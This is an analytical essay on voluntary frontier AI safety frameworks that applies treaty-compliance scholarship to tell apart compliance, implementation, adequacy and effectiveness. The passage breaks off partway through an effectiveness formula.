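# Compliance and Effectiveness as Outcomes in Evaluating Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

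## What are voluntary AI safety frameworks, and what could it mean for them to work?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will keep severe risks from its most capable models at a level it regards as acceptable. "Developer" here means a company that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The risks are mostly of mass harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The documents have various names, including Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework.

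Lawyers use the term "soft law" for instruments that state expectations or promises but create no legally enforceable duty. The frameworks began as soft law, and Anthropic (2026) still called its own a "voluntary framework" when it announced the third version. The term fits less well now that European Union and California laws refer to such frameworks, but developers still largely decide what they promise.

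Earlier, in July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run the model. They would make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to research social risks and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change. The commitments did not specify what level of danger would require a company to act, or what it would do if a test came out badly.

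The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, went further on both points. Signatories agreed to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework. Four more companies have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

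*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks and found that twelve developers had published one by September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR counted the same twelve in December 2025. At that point, six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

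Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind only days before, so the Seoul commitments cannot explain why those three exist. Seven of the other nine frameworks in Zhu's corpus appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the Paris summit, by which the signatories had promised to publish. This timing suggests that the Seoul commitments led some companies to write a framework, or at least to publish it by then.

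### How a framework is built

Most frameworks start from threat models, which are plausible ways an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. METR found three to be the most common: a model helps malicious actors develop biological weapons, automates cyberattacks, or speeds up AI development by doing AI research at the level of human experts.

The developer derives a capability threshold from each threat model, which is the point at which an AI model's abilities would open that pathway or make it much easier. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, applies to a model that gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Magic, a company that builds coding models, uses a score of 50% on a programming test called LiveCodeBench as its first trigger. Most developers stay closer to OpenAI's qualitative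 approach. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical levels, and says it prefers qualitative thresholds because knowledge of the risks is still changing.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to come to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis by more than a hundred experts, observes that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer can therefore know that a model has crossed its capability threshold without having stated how much risk that entails.

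The developer runs evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. These range from sets of expert questions to trials that compare how well novices do with and without the model. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything the model can do. If they make too little effort, they can miss that the model has crossed the threshold, and the measures tied to it won't take effect. In METR's comparison, seven of the twelve frameworks addressed elicitation, and nine stated when or how often the developer would test.

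The core of the document is what the developer promises to do after a positive result. Bengio and colleagues describe many of the promises as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a given measure if a model reaches a given capability. The measures are mainly security for the model weights and restrictions on use, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, or access for approved customers only. For example, under Meta's April 2026 framework, which Zhu quotes, Meta will deploy a model that reaches its "high" risk level "only if sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated" to bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

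The last part of a framework deals with internal governance, including who decides whether all this has happened. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, approves threat models. NVIDIA requires an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, to approve models with its highest risk score. Every framework that METR examined had some provision for accountability and for updates, but such provisions can be minimal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies, finds that developers' frameworks are fuller than before but have "weak teeth". Some lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

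Not every document follows this plan. Cohere and NVIDIA cover more ordinary harms alongside or instead of catastrophic ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has separate chapters on a safety roadmap and on periodic risk reports, with rules for outside review of those reports. The common plan is still close enough for most purposes, including working out what a study of such a document could measure.

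### From text to harm

A written promise can only prevent a catastrophe by way of several intermediate steps. Meta's clause on high-risk models illustrates them.

| Link in the chain | What it is in the case of Meta's clause | Where a researcher could look |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The promise to deploy only with sufficient mitigations | The published framework |
| Implementation | Meta assigns staff, designs the tests, builds the filters and sets up a release procedure | Internal records, interviews |
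| Conduct | Meta releases the model with the mitigations in place, releases it without them, or holds it back | Release dates, test reports, the behaviour of the released model |
| Level of risk | The chance that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe | Risk estimates, attempts to break the safeguards |
| Harm | The catastrophe happens or it does not | Incident records |

A commitment can succeed at one step in this chain and fail at the next. Meta could implement the clause by building good filters, then fall short in its conduct by releasing a model without them under commercial pressure. It could also follow the clause exactly, but with filters that a determined attacker gets around in an afternoon. Even a large change in risk may not show up in the record of harms, since catastrophes are rare with or without safeguards.

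Compliance is the match between a company's conduct and the text of its commitment. A researcher studying it asks whether Meta held back every high-risk model whose mitigations were not yet sufficient. Implementation is part of how a company comes to comply, and sometimes part of the promise itself, as in Meta's clause, which requires mitigations that Meta has "implemented". But evidence about implementation is often second-hand. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) sensibly distinguished companies that had signed the commitments from those that had published a framework and those that had substantially implemented one. For implementation, however, it relied on self-report, which is evidence that a developer produces about itself and that nobody else has checked, in this case the companies' own survey answers.

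A framework is adequate if risk would stay acceptable as long as the developer followed it completely. A researcher can therefore assess adequacy without knowing what the developer does. An inadequate framework may omit a major threat, set its thresholds too high, or prescribe safeguards too weak for the danger.

Vague wording makes both compliance and effectiveness harder to assess. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and concluded that commitments are often too vague for a reader to tell whether the planned responses are adequate or whether the developer has kept its word. Meta's phrase "sufficient mitigations", for example, leaves Meta to decide what is sufficient.

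Effectiveness differs from both because it is a claim about cause. A framework is effective if it brought about some desirable change that would not otherwise have occurred. Establishing this requires a comparison with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the framework. Because nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, effectiveness is much harder to establish than compliance. The term is also ambiguous, since the change could be in conduct or in the effects of that conduct.

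### Definitions from the study of treaties

Scholars of international law faced the same ambiguity decades earlier, in research on whether treaties work. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as "a state of conformity or identity between an actor's behavior and specified rule". He deliberately leaves causes out of this definition, so an actor whose behaviour matches the rule complies, whether out of respect for the rule, by habit or by accident.

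Raustiala defines implementation as "the process of putting international commitments into practice". For a state, this means passing laws, issuing regulations, setting up institutions and enforcing the rules. The nearest equivalents in a company are internal policies, staff, tests and technical controls. Implementation usually comes before compliance, but neither guarantees the other. A state may pass all the required laws and still miss its target, while a state whose practice already matches the treaty complies without taking any new measures. Likewise, a developer that has always tested its models before release complies with a promise to do so as soon as it publishes the promise.

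Raustiala distinguishes three senses in which a rule can be effective:

- It changes behaviour in ways that further the rule's goals.
- It improves the state of the underlying problem.
- It achieves its inherent policy objectives.

In the first sense, a framework is effective if it changes the developer's conduct in a desired way. If a developer responded to its own thresholds by testing less thoroughly, so that no model ever seemed to reach them, the framework would have changed the developer's conduct but would still be ineffective in this sense.

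For frameworks, the second and third senses can differ, though they are easy to confuse. A framework's objective is normally to keep the risk from one company's models acceptable, while the underlying problem is the risk from advanced AI as a whole, which also depends on what other developers do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of how the leading companies set their thresholds, points out that a company's safety measures are less effective if its competitors do not adopt comparable ones. A developer could therefore fully meet its own objective while the overall risk grew because a rival had released an equally capable model with no safeguards.

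Raustiala adopts the first sense, and counts a rule as effective if it leads to "observable, desired behavioral change". He concedes that most people have something closer to the second in mind when they ask whether a treaty works. He uses the more modest definition because so many factors affect a complex international problem that it is often impossible to isolate the contribution of any one rule. The same difficulty arises with AI risk, and may be worse there, since pollution in the air can at least be measured. But under the modest definition, a framework could count as effective because it changed a developer's conduct as intended, even if the resulting safeguards were weak and reduced the risk very little.

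He developed these definitions for states and treaties, though he considered them applicable, with minor variations, to any legal rule or standard. A framework is not a legal rule, but the definitions do not depend on whether a rule is binding, so they can be applied to frameworks with little difficulty.

### What is known so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest recent assessment, calls the effectiveness of the frameworks "uncertain" and describes external assessments of developers' compliance as "limited". Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage of assessments to the newness of most frameworks, the scarcity of public information, and the absence of standardised external audits. They expect adherence to vary between companies and between types of risk, because an earlier study found that companies had fulfilled previous voluntary commitments unevenly.

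The report's discussion of effectiveness draws on several of the ideas above. Some of the evidence concerns adequacy, such as the narrow range of risks that frameworks cover and their imperfect fit with international risk management standards. Some of it concerns implementation and compliance. None of it compares a developer's conduct with what that developer would have done without a framework, as effectiveness in Raustiala's sense requires. The report set out to summarise existing research, so this is hardly a failing. It does mean that "uncertain" covers at least three separate gaps in knowledge, and that a study could close one without narrowing the others.

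These gaps have become more pressing because the "if" conditions in the commitments have started to be met. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A researcher with enough access could now check whether those safeguards matched what each developer had promised for that threshold. Even a perfect match would not show whether the developers would have added the same safeguards anyway, for fear of lawsuits or a scandal.

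## How can compliance and effectiveness come apart?

Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, distinguishes four combinations of high and low compliance and effectiveness, because actors can comply with a rule that had no effect on their conduct or fall short of one that greatly improved it.

In the history of oil pollution at sea, compliance and effectiveness were first both low and later both high. From 1954, treaties limited the oil that tankers could discharge in routine operations such as tank cleaning. Hardly anyone could observe a discharge on the high seas, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). In 1978 governments began to require segregated ballast tanks, which keep the water that steadies an empty ship separate from its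 oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost all owners installed them.

| | Conduct changed | Conduct changed little |
|---|---|---|
| **High compliance** | Tanker equipment rules after 1978 | Whaling quotas |
| **Low compliance** | US clean-air standards, speed limits | Tanker discharge limits before 1978 |

The whaling, clean-air and speed-limit cases are the difficult ones for anyone studying safety frameworks, because a researcher who measured only compliance would misjudge effectiveness.

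### Kept promises that change little

For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set total catch quotas at roughly the level of industry demand. Raustiala describes compliance as nearly perfect, leaving aside later evidence that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Yet the quotas produced almost none of the desired change in conduct, because they matched what whalers were already doing. He makes a similar point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which many states that were not developing nuclear weapons anyway promise not to develop them.

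Parties can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet Union collapsed, factories produced less and so polluted less, and the new states fully complied with many environmental treaties without having done anything to implement them. Raustiala expected many breaches once their economies recovered, and he uses the case to warn against judging compliance at a single point in time. The warning also applies to AI developers, because a company whose models are all far below its capability thresholds complies with every clause about dangerous models without doing anything.

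Sometimes the parties choose a baseline or standard that lets them comply with little further change. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries measured their cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990 levels. Meyer points out that this let Russia count the huge fall in emissions after the Soviet collapse, which had already happened when Russia ratified the treaty. In the negotiations over acid rain in Europe and North America, the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed. A percentage cut from the date of the negotiations would have been considerably harder for the United States because it had already made the cheapest reductions.

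These cases depend on stringency, which is how much a commitment demands beyond what the party would have done anyway. If stringency is zero, a party can comply perfectly without the commitment having any effect. Raustiala applies this to the legal scholar Louis Henkin's famous remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Henkin meant it as evidence that international law matters. Raustiala replies that the remark would be just as true if the rules merely mirrored what states did.

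### Broken rules that change conduct

A demanding rule can be effective even when compliance is low. Many US cities fail to meet the national standards under the Clean Air Act, and Los Angeles had failed for decades when Raustiala wrote. In the late 1980s, the city could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days a year. The government's estimate for 1999 was under 60. A record that showed only whether cities met the standard would have listed Los Angeles as noncompliant in both periods, although its air had improved a great deal.

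Raustiala admits that many factors may have contributed to this improvement, so the fall in bad days does not by itself show what the Act achieved. He claims only that the law appears to have led to appreciably better air in many cities. He adds that regulators often treat such standards as opening positions in a long negotiation, so they expect considerable non-compliance from the start. Congress even wrote into the Clean Water Act that all water pollution should end by 1985.

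His other example is speed limits. Most drivers exceed them, but probably drive more slowly than they would without a limit. There was a partial test in the 1990s, when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5%. Most drivers hardly changed their speed, which suggests that habit and informal norms had already governed it, while the limit had considerably restrained a small group.

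However, part of the increase in the Montana figures may reflect a change in who was on the road rather than in how people drove. Most of the very fast drivers came from other states, and the new rule may have attracted some of them.

The clean-air and whaling cases are opposites because a legislature can impose a rule on a minority that dislikes it, so domestic law can require far more than those it regulates already do. States have to consent to a treaty, and they can protect their compliance record by agreeing only to what they will manage. A developer that writes its own safety framework has even more freedom than a state, because it doesn't have to bargain with anyone over the text.

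### Why good compliance may be bad news

Scholars of treaties long disagreed about whether high compliance is impressive. The managerial school, whose best-known statement is *On Compliance* (1993) by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, observed that states generally keep their treaties even though there is very little enforcement. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) summarises the school's explanation that states tend to comply for reasons of efficiency, interest and respect for norms. On this view, when a state does break a rule, it is usually because the text is ambiguous or the state lacks the money or administrative capacity to comply. Unexpected social and economic changes can also put a target out of reach.

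If this diagnosis is right, punishment is mostly pointless, since it can't fix confusion or poverty. Chayes and Chayes called coercive enforcement "as misguided as it is costly". They preferred to give struggling states technical and financial help, settle the meaning of disputed terms, and make every state's conduct more transparent.

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but argued that this did not show enforcement was unnecessary. They illustrated the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts equally few wrong notes in both places and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that the orchestras choose their music, and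 those with little time to rehearse may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

States choose their treaties from many possible agreements, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Undemanding treaties are therefore overrepresented among those that exist. To correct for this, a researcher needs to know how stringent each treaty is. Downs and colleagues call stringency the "depth of cooperation" and measure it by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

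The next step connects depth with enforcement. Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100% if they had no treaty. Both benefit if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still if it keeps its own tariff up while the other cuts. If one country cheats, the other responds by abandoning the treaty for a certain number of periods, during which both lose its benefits. Cheating does not pay as long as

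D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (C − N)

Here D is what a country gets in one period by cheating while the other complies, C is what it gets when both comply, and N is what it gets when there is no treaty. T is the number of periods of retaliation, and δ is how much a country values the next period's payoff relative to the present one. The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the loss from the retaliation that follows. With δ at 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of retaliation and 19 for permanent retaliation.

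As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so longer retaliation is needed to sustain the agreement. In the paper's example, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. These percentages depend on the assumed payoffs, and only the general finding that more demanding treaties need more enforcement applies to other cases.

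High compliance without enforcement may therefore mean that states are willing to keep any agreement they sign, even a demanding one, or that they have signed only agreements they had little incentive to break. A researcher cannot determine which is true from compliance rates alone.

### Were the treaties really undemanding?

Downs and colleagues looked at particular treaties, beginning with arms control. The interim agreement from the first round of US–Soviet strategic arms talks froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The treaty from the second round still allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Neither side needed much enforcement to comply with these terms.

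In trade, by contrast, enforcement grew as commitments became more demanding. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a party to a dispute could veto findings against it, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose procedures authorise retaliation unless members unanimously reject it.

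Downs and colleagues also dispute that breaches are mostly innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and several of its signatories violated it. It allowed battle cruisers to be converted into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came to nearly 36,000 tons each, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Unclear treaty wording does not explain breaches of this kind.

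The evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. The natural test would have been to calculate whether depth and enforcement are correlated, but strongly enforced treaties were too rare for Downs and colleagues to do this. Some deep agreements also had no enforcement provisions, such as the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts may have been less deep than they seem, because the Soviet system, the baseline for measuring them, was disappearing. They may be right, but a critic could fairly object that choosing a different baseline can make almost any awkward case look shallow.

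Judgments of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals depend heavily on this choice. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that the protocol largely codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most of the cutbacks came before ratification. Raustiala treats the protocol as a success and attributes much of its effect to its regular reviews. Both sides agree that the parties largely complied, but they disagree about what would have happened without the treaty.

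Scholars disagree about the tanker rules too. Downs and colleagues argue that the equipment standard worked because ports could refuse or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator some $20,000. Raustiala notes that ports rarely used this power. He gives more weight to the shipbuilders and to the classification societies that certify ships, whose approval owners needed to get insurance. Once a shipyard had built the tanks in, the owner also had no later opportunity to cheat. A demanding rule can therefore succeed without an official who regularly punishes breaches, but something still has to make breaking it expensive or impractical.

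Later research softened the dispute over remedies. Tallberg studied the European Union, where the Commission helps member states to comply and also takes them to court, with sanctions as a last resort. He found that the incentive to cheat and a lack of capacity were both common causes of non-compliance there, and that assistance and coercion worked best in combination. But compliance is still a poor measure of effect, because a system could be excellent at securing compliance with rules that require nothing new.

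For AI frameworks, the argument suggests that evaluators should check how stringent a framework is before praising a company's perfect compliance with it. It also suggests that a framework with real costs, such as one that would force a company to hold back a profitable model while its rivals released theirs, will need more outside pressure than one that describes existing practice. Downs and colleagues derived this argument for situations in which each party gains by cheating while others comply. Competition between developers looks like such a situation, at least where safeguards are expensive or slow a release.

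### What a compliance rate can leave out

Meyer accepts that compliance does not prove effectiveness, but he argues that people are too quick to treat a breach as proof that a rule has failed. He gives two main reasons why compliance rates can make international law look weaker than it is.

The meaning of a rule is often unsettled when the parties sign it, and they continue to negotiate it by arguing over who has complied. A state accused of a breach may be committed to the treaty but prefer a reading under which it gains more. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, a committee considers reports of non-compliance and sends recommendations to a meeting of all the parties, who make the obligation more precise as they decide what to do about each case. A researcher who counts every such dispute as a failure will be counting part of the process that gives the rule its influence.

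Some governments also join a treaty expecting to fall short of it. A new democracy may sign a human rights treaty to put pressure on its successors, who may care less about those rights. The later government may comply only partly, yet behave better than it would have without the treaty. Meyer also cites research by Beth Simmons, a political scientist, who found that ratification can improve human rights practices in countries with independent courts and citizens who mobilise around the issue.

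Marc Levy, whose study Raustiala draws on, argued that the rules of Europe's acid rain treaty worked mainly as a public record of which governments had accepted which standard. Britain suffered little from acid rain and had little reason of its own to act. But the treaty's targets gave British campaigners and foreign critics a clear benchmark for judging the British government, and their pressure helped change its policy. When a treaty works this way, a breach can be useful because it gives critics a specific failure to point to.

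But a breach does not have this effect on its own. Levy's account depends on governments that are open and responsive enough for public demands to reach them, and Simmons's finding depends on courts and organised citizens. A developer that missed its own target would feel comparable pressure only if outsiders learned of the miss and had some leverage over the company, for instance as customers, employees or legislators. If nobody is watching, low compliance may indeed mean that the commitment is ineffective.

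### Can a promise achieve more because it is not binding?

If parties write weak rules because they fear breaking them, they might aim higher when their promises have no legal force. Raustiala found some evidence for this in agreements on North Sea pollution. The surrounding states made both binding and non-binding commitments, and the non-binding ones were far more ambitious. These consisted of percentage cuts in major pollutants, which made progress easy to assess, and proved fairly effective. Governments later turned some of them into binding law.

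He found a similar pattern in the control of nitrogen oxides, pollutants from engines and power stations that contribute to acid rain. A binding protocol of 1988 required states only to freeze their emissions at the 1987 level by a set date. A smaller group of states also pledged to cut theirs by 30%, and deliberately left that pledge non-binding. Detailed case studies suggested that emissions in these states probably fell further than they would have without the pledge, and that the stricter target led to regulation that governments probably would not have attempted otherwise.

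Raustiala's explanation is that governments often do not know in advance what they will be able to carry out or how much it will cost. If a target is binding, they set it low to leave a large margin of error. A non-binding target lets them try something difficult and adjust as they learn. However, it is less credible, because a binding treaty is a stronger signal that a government intends to do what it promised.

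He is careful not to overstate this evidence. The claims about nitrogen oxides depend heavily on a judgement of what would have happened otherwise, and an obvious rival explanation is that the states that volunteered for a 30% cut may have been those already most willing to make one. This would be a selection effect, a false appearance of impact that arises because signatories already differ from non-signatories.

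Non-binding commitments also seemed to work best when the parties regularly reviewed how each was carrying them out, at a political level high enough to keep governments' attention. Raustiala calls the evidence for this link "not robust", but it fits the North Sea case, which involved both ministers and technical experts. He adds that such commitments may suit liberal democracies best, since these democracies are used to outside scrutiny.

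These findings give some support to the idea that a voluntary AI framework could change conduct, but much less if the framework has no regular outside review or its targets are too vague for a reviewer to assess. It is also unclear whether companies share the governments' fear of legal obligation in particular. A developer may worry just as much about bad publicity from a missed promise, which would give it the same reason to promise little whether or not the promise is binding.

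### Two gaps within an organisation

The cases so far have mostly concerned states, but research on organisations has a related idea called decoupling, which originally meant that an organisation adopts a policy for show and carries on as before. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this describes only a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation does not do what its policy requires. There can also be a gap between means and ends, where the organisation follows its policy but this does little for the policy's purpose. They consider this second gap more prevalent and more consequential today, as growing demands for accountability push organisations to align their practice with their policies.

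A gap between policy and practice is non-compliance. For example, a developer is non-compliant if it promises to test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons but skips some. The policy may still have had an effect, as the Los Angeles case shows.

A gap between means and ends is a form of ineffective compliance. Unlike the whalers, who complied without changing what they did, a developer with this gap may have changed a great deal. It might hire a testing team, delay its releases and run every test it promised, and still miss the danger because the tests cannot detect it. The framework would then be effective in Raustiala's modest sense, but it would not have reduced the risk.

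The gap between compliance and effectiveness is hardest to notice where it is hard to tell what a practice accomplishes. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a study of voluntary sustainability standards, Wijen (2014) argues that the gap prevails where practices, their causes and their results are all difficult to understand. Safeguards against rare catastrophes fit that description well.

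Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to develop ever more complex internal structures, to constantly reform themselves, and often to divert resources away from their core goals. Researchers should therefore be wary of treating new committees and longer procedures as signs that a framework is reducing risk. They may be such signs, but an organisation may also produce them because it has to show effort and cannot show results.

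### Two companies

To illustrate the main distinctions, suppose two AI companies each publish a promise to test a certain share of their releases for dangerous capabilities.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases tested before the promise | 90% | 20% |
| Share promised | 80% | 100% |
| Releases tested afterwards | 90% | 70% |
| Compliance | Full | In breach, 30 points short |
| Change from the earlier rate | None | Up 50 points |

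Company A has kept its promise without changing anything, and it could test fewer releases than before and still comply. Company B has broken its promise on nearly a third of its releases, but it has more than tripled the share of releases it tests. Company A would therefore rank above Company B on compliance but below it on improvement.

The 50 points count as an effect of B's promise only if B would otherwise have stayed at 20%. If its customers had started to insist on testing, and B would have reached 60% without the promise, then the promise added only 10 points. Company A's promise may also have had an effect, even though A's figures before and after are identical. If competition would otherwise have driven A's testing down to 60%, the promise may have prevented a fall of 30 points.

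The larger improvement does not make B the safer company either. A still tests a greater share of its releases, so someone who had to rely on one company's next model, knowing nothing else, would have reason to prefer A's. B's 50-point gain in testing might have reduced the risk very little if the untested 30% included its most capable models, or if its tests were too weak to reveal a dangerous capability.

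## Which of the two should a study take as its outcome?

A researcher with complete data on Company A and Company B would still have to decide whether to judge them by compliance or by improvement. A study's outcome, or dependent variable, is what it measures and tries to explain. Scholars of treaties have long argued over which outcome to use, and most have defended compliance, change in conduct, or progress on the problem that led to the treaty.

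### The case for compliance

The simplest argument for measuring compliance is moral. When a company makes a public promise, other people plan around it. A legislator may hold off on a bill, or a hospital may build a service on the company's model. If the company breaks the promise, it wrongs them even when no harm follows, just as a babysitter who leaves a sleeping child alone does wrong even if the child never wakes. A study that measured only effects would miss this kind of failure.

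Outsiders have reasons to rely on safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list several groups that can use public assessments of the frameworks, including regulators, investors and companies that build products on the models. A developer can weaken the moral argument by calling its framework provisional, since nobody can then count on a clause being permanent. But outsiders can still expect the developer to follow the clause until it announces a change.

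Rivals may also need to know whether a developer keeps its word. Howse and Teitel, in *Beyond Compliance* (2010), are mostly critical of research on compliance, but they accept that it matters when each party acts only because it expects the others to act too. In their example of a disarmament treaty, one side might disarm while the other secretly builds up its arsenal. Developers are in a similar position if each would delay a dangerous model only as long as its competitors did the same. Each would then need to know whether the others had kept their promises, and would have little use for an account of why. One breach could also lead to others, because several developers measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

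This argument applies to only some of the commitments in a framework. Howse and Teitel complain that compliance researchers give human rights treaties, which do not depend on reciprocity in this way, at least as much attention as treaties that do. Likewise, a promise to publish a test report mostly does not depend on what rivals do, though a promise to halt development may.

Compliance also has a practical advantage as an outcome, because a researcher can't assess it without first working out what the rule requires. Meyer gives the example of treaties that promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment". Nobody can tell whether a state has complied until someone spells out which actions the phrase forbids. Even a percentage cut in emissions requires agreement on how to measure them. Working out what a framework requires would quickly expose the clauses that require nothing definite.

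Studying effectiveness probably requires some of this work too, although Meyer thinks it requires none, since a researcher only needs to know whether the law changed behaviour. If the change has to be a desired one, as in Raustiala's definition, the researcher must at least know what the rule was for. For example, if a developer doubled its security staff in the year after it published a framework, a researcher who didn't know what the framework asked for would have little basis for connecting the two.

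A clear standard can make compliance look more clear-cut than it is. Kingsbury (1998), in *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions*, observes that states often care more about the degree and circumstances of conformity than about a yes-or-no verdict. He adds that even knowing fully how far states conform would not explain how law and behaviour are causally related.

### The case for change in conduct

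Researchers who prefer change in conduct as the outcome usually start from the gap between compliance and effectiveness. Raustiala argues that the main aim of a treaty is to change behaviour in ways that would not otherwise have occurred, so a study should look for those changes. He considers compliance data "helpful but insufficient". For example, such data can show whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the speed limit slows traffic.

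The political scientist Lisa Martin went further in her 2012 chapter "Against Compliance". She argued that scholars had devoted much effort to compliance when they really wanted to know how institutions change what states do. The blog post *What we talk about when we talk about compliance* quotes her example of a state that joins an environmental treaty and modestly reduces its emissions, but not enough to meet the requirement. A researcher who recorded compliance as yes or no could miss the improvement, as with the air in Los Angeles.

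Martin also asks whether governments have strategies about compliance, or only strategies about policies. The same doubt applies to companies. A developer's managers may decide how long to test a model based on cost and competition, and only afterwards check whether their decision satisfies the framework. In that case, compliance would be a by-product of decisions that the framework did not influence.

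The best reply to Martin is that compliance can help a researcher find effects. Duck of Minerva's *Are you for or against compliance?* (2013), a post on a world politics blog, accepts many of her criticisms but defends compliance as the first step in assessing what a rule does. Its author had just obeyed a university rule to post course syllabi early, and suspected that many colleagues had posted syllabi with blanks where the readings should be. The rule probably did little for students, but someone who knew that teachers had complied could then ask why it had helped so little.

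The post also mentions research on "inconvenient compliance" with European Union law, an idea that is useful for frameworks. Holding back a finished, profitable model because a promised safeguard is not ready is much better evidence of the framework's influence than publishing a report the developer would have written anyway. It is not proof, since fear of a scandal could also explain the delay.

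Change in conduct is a reasonable default outcome for research on whether frameworks work. It is a causal outcome, and much of it is observable, unlike the probability of a catastrophe. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and can test some of its safeguards. But they cannot see what the company would have done without the framework, which is a particular problem when the company writes its own rules. Managers who worry about biological weapons may write a biology clause and also build biology filters, so the two would appear together even if neither caused the other.

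### The case for solving the problem

Young's *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011) treats progress on the underlying problem as the core meaning of effectiveness. In this literature, a regime is a treaty together with the norms and practices around it. Young regards changes in behaviour as a less ambitious measure, along with the rules and infrastructure that put a regime into practice.

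Raustiala avoided this outcome because many factors affect a complex problem. In a passage he quotes, Young and Marc Levy add that data over time are often poor, and that a problem serious enough to prompt a treaty usually prompts other efforts too. This last obstacle is likely to be large for AI, since a developer may strengthen its safeguards in the same year that it publishes a framework, faces a new law and loses a customer over safety.

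Whether a study measures conduct or problem-solving affects its results. Young reports an analysis of 37 cases, which found that half of the regimes changed behaviour but only 35% played a significant part in solving the problem. Another analysis, of 172 cases, found that regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52% of the situations where the problem had improved. That figure excludes situations where the problem stayed the same or got worse, so it is not an overall success rate. Young observes that some disagreements about whether regimes work come from different definitions and methods, not from different views of how the regimes performed.

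Some researchers have tried to put regimes on a common scale by comparing them with an ideal:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

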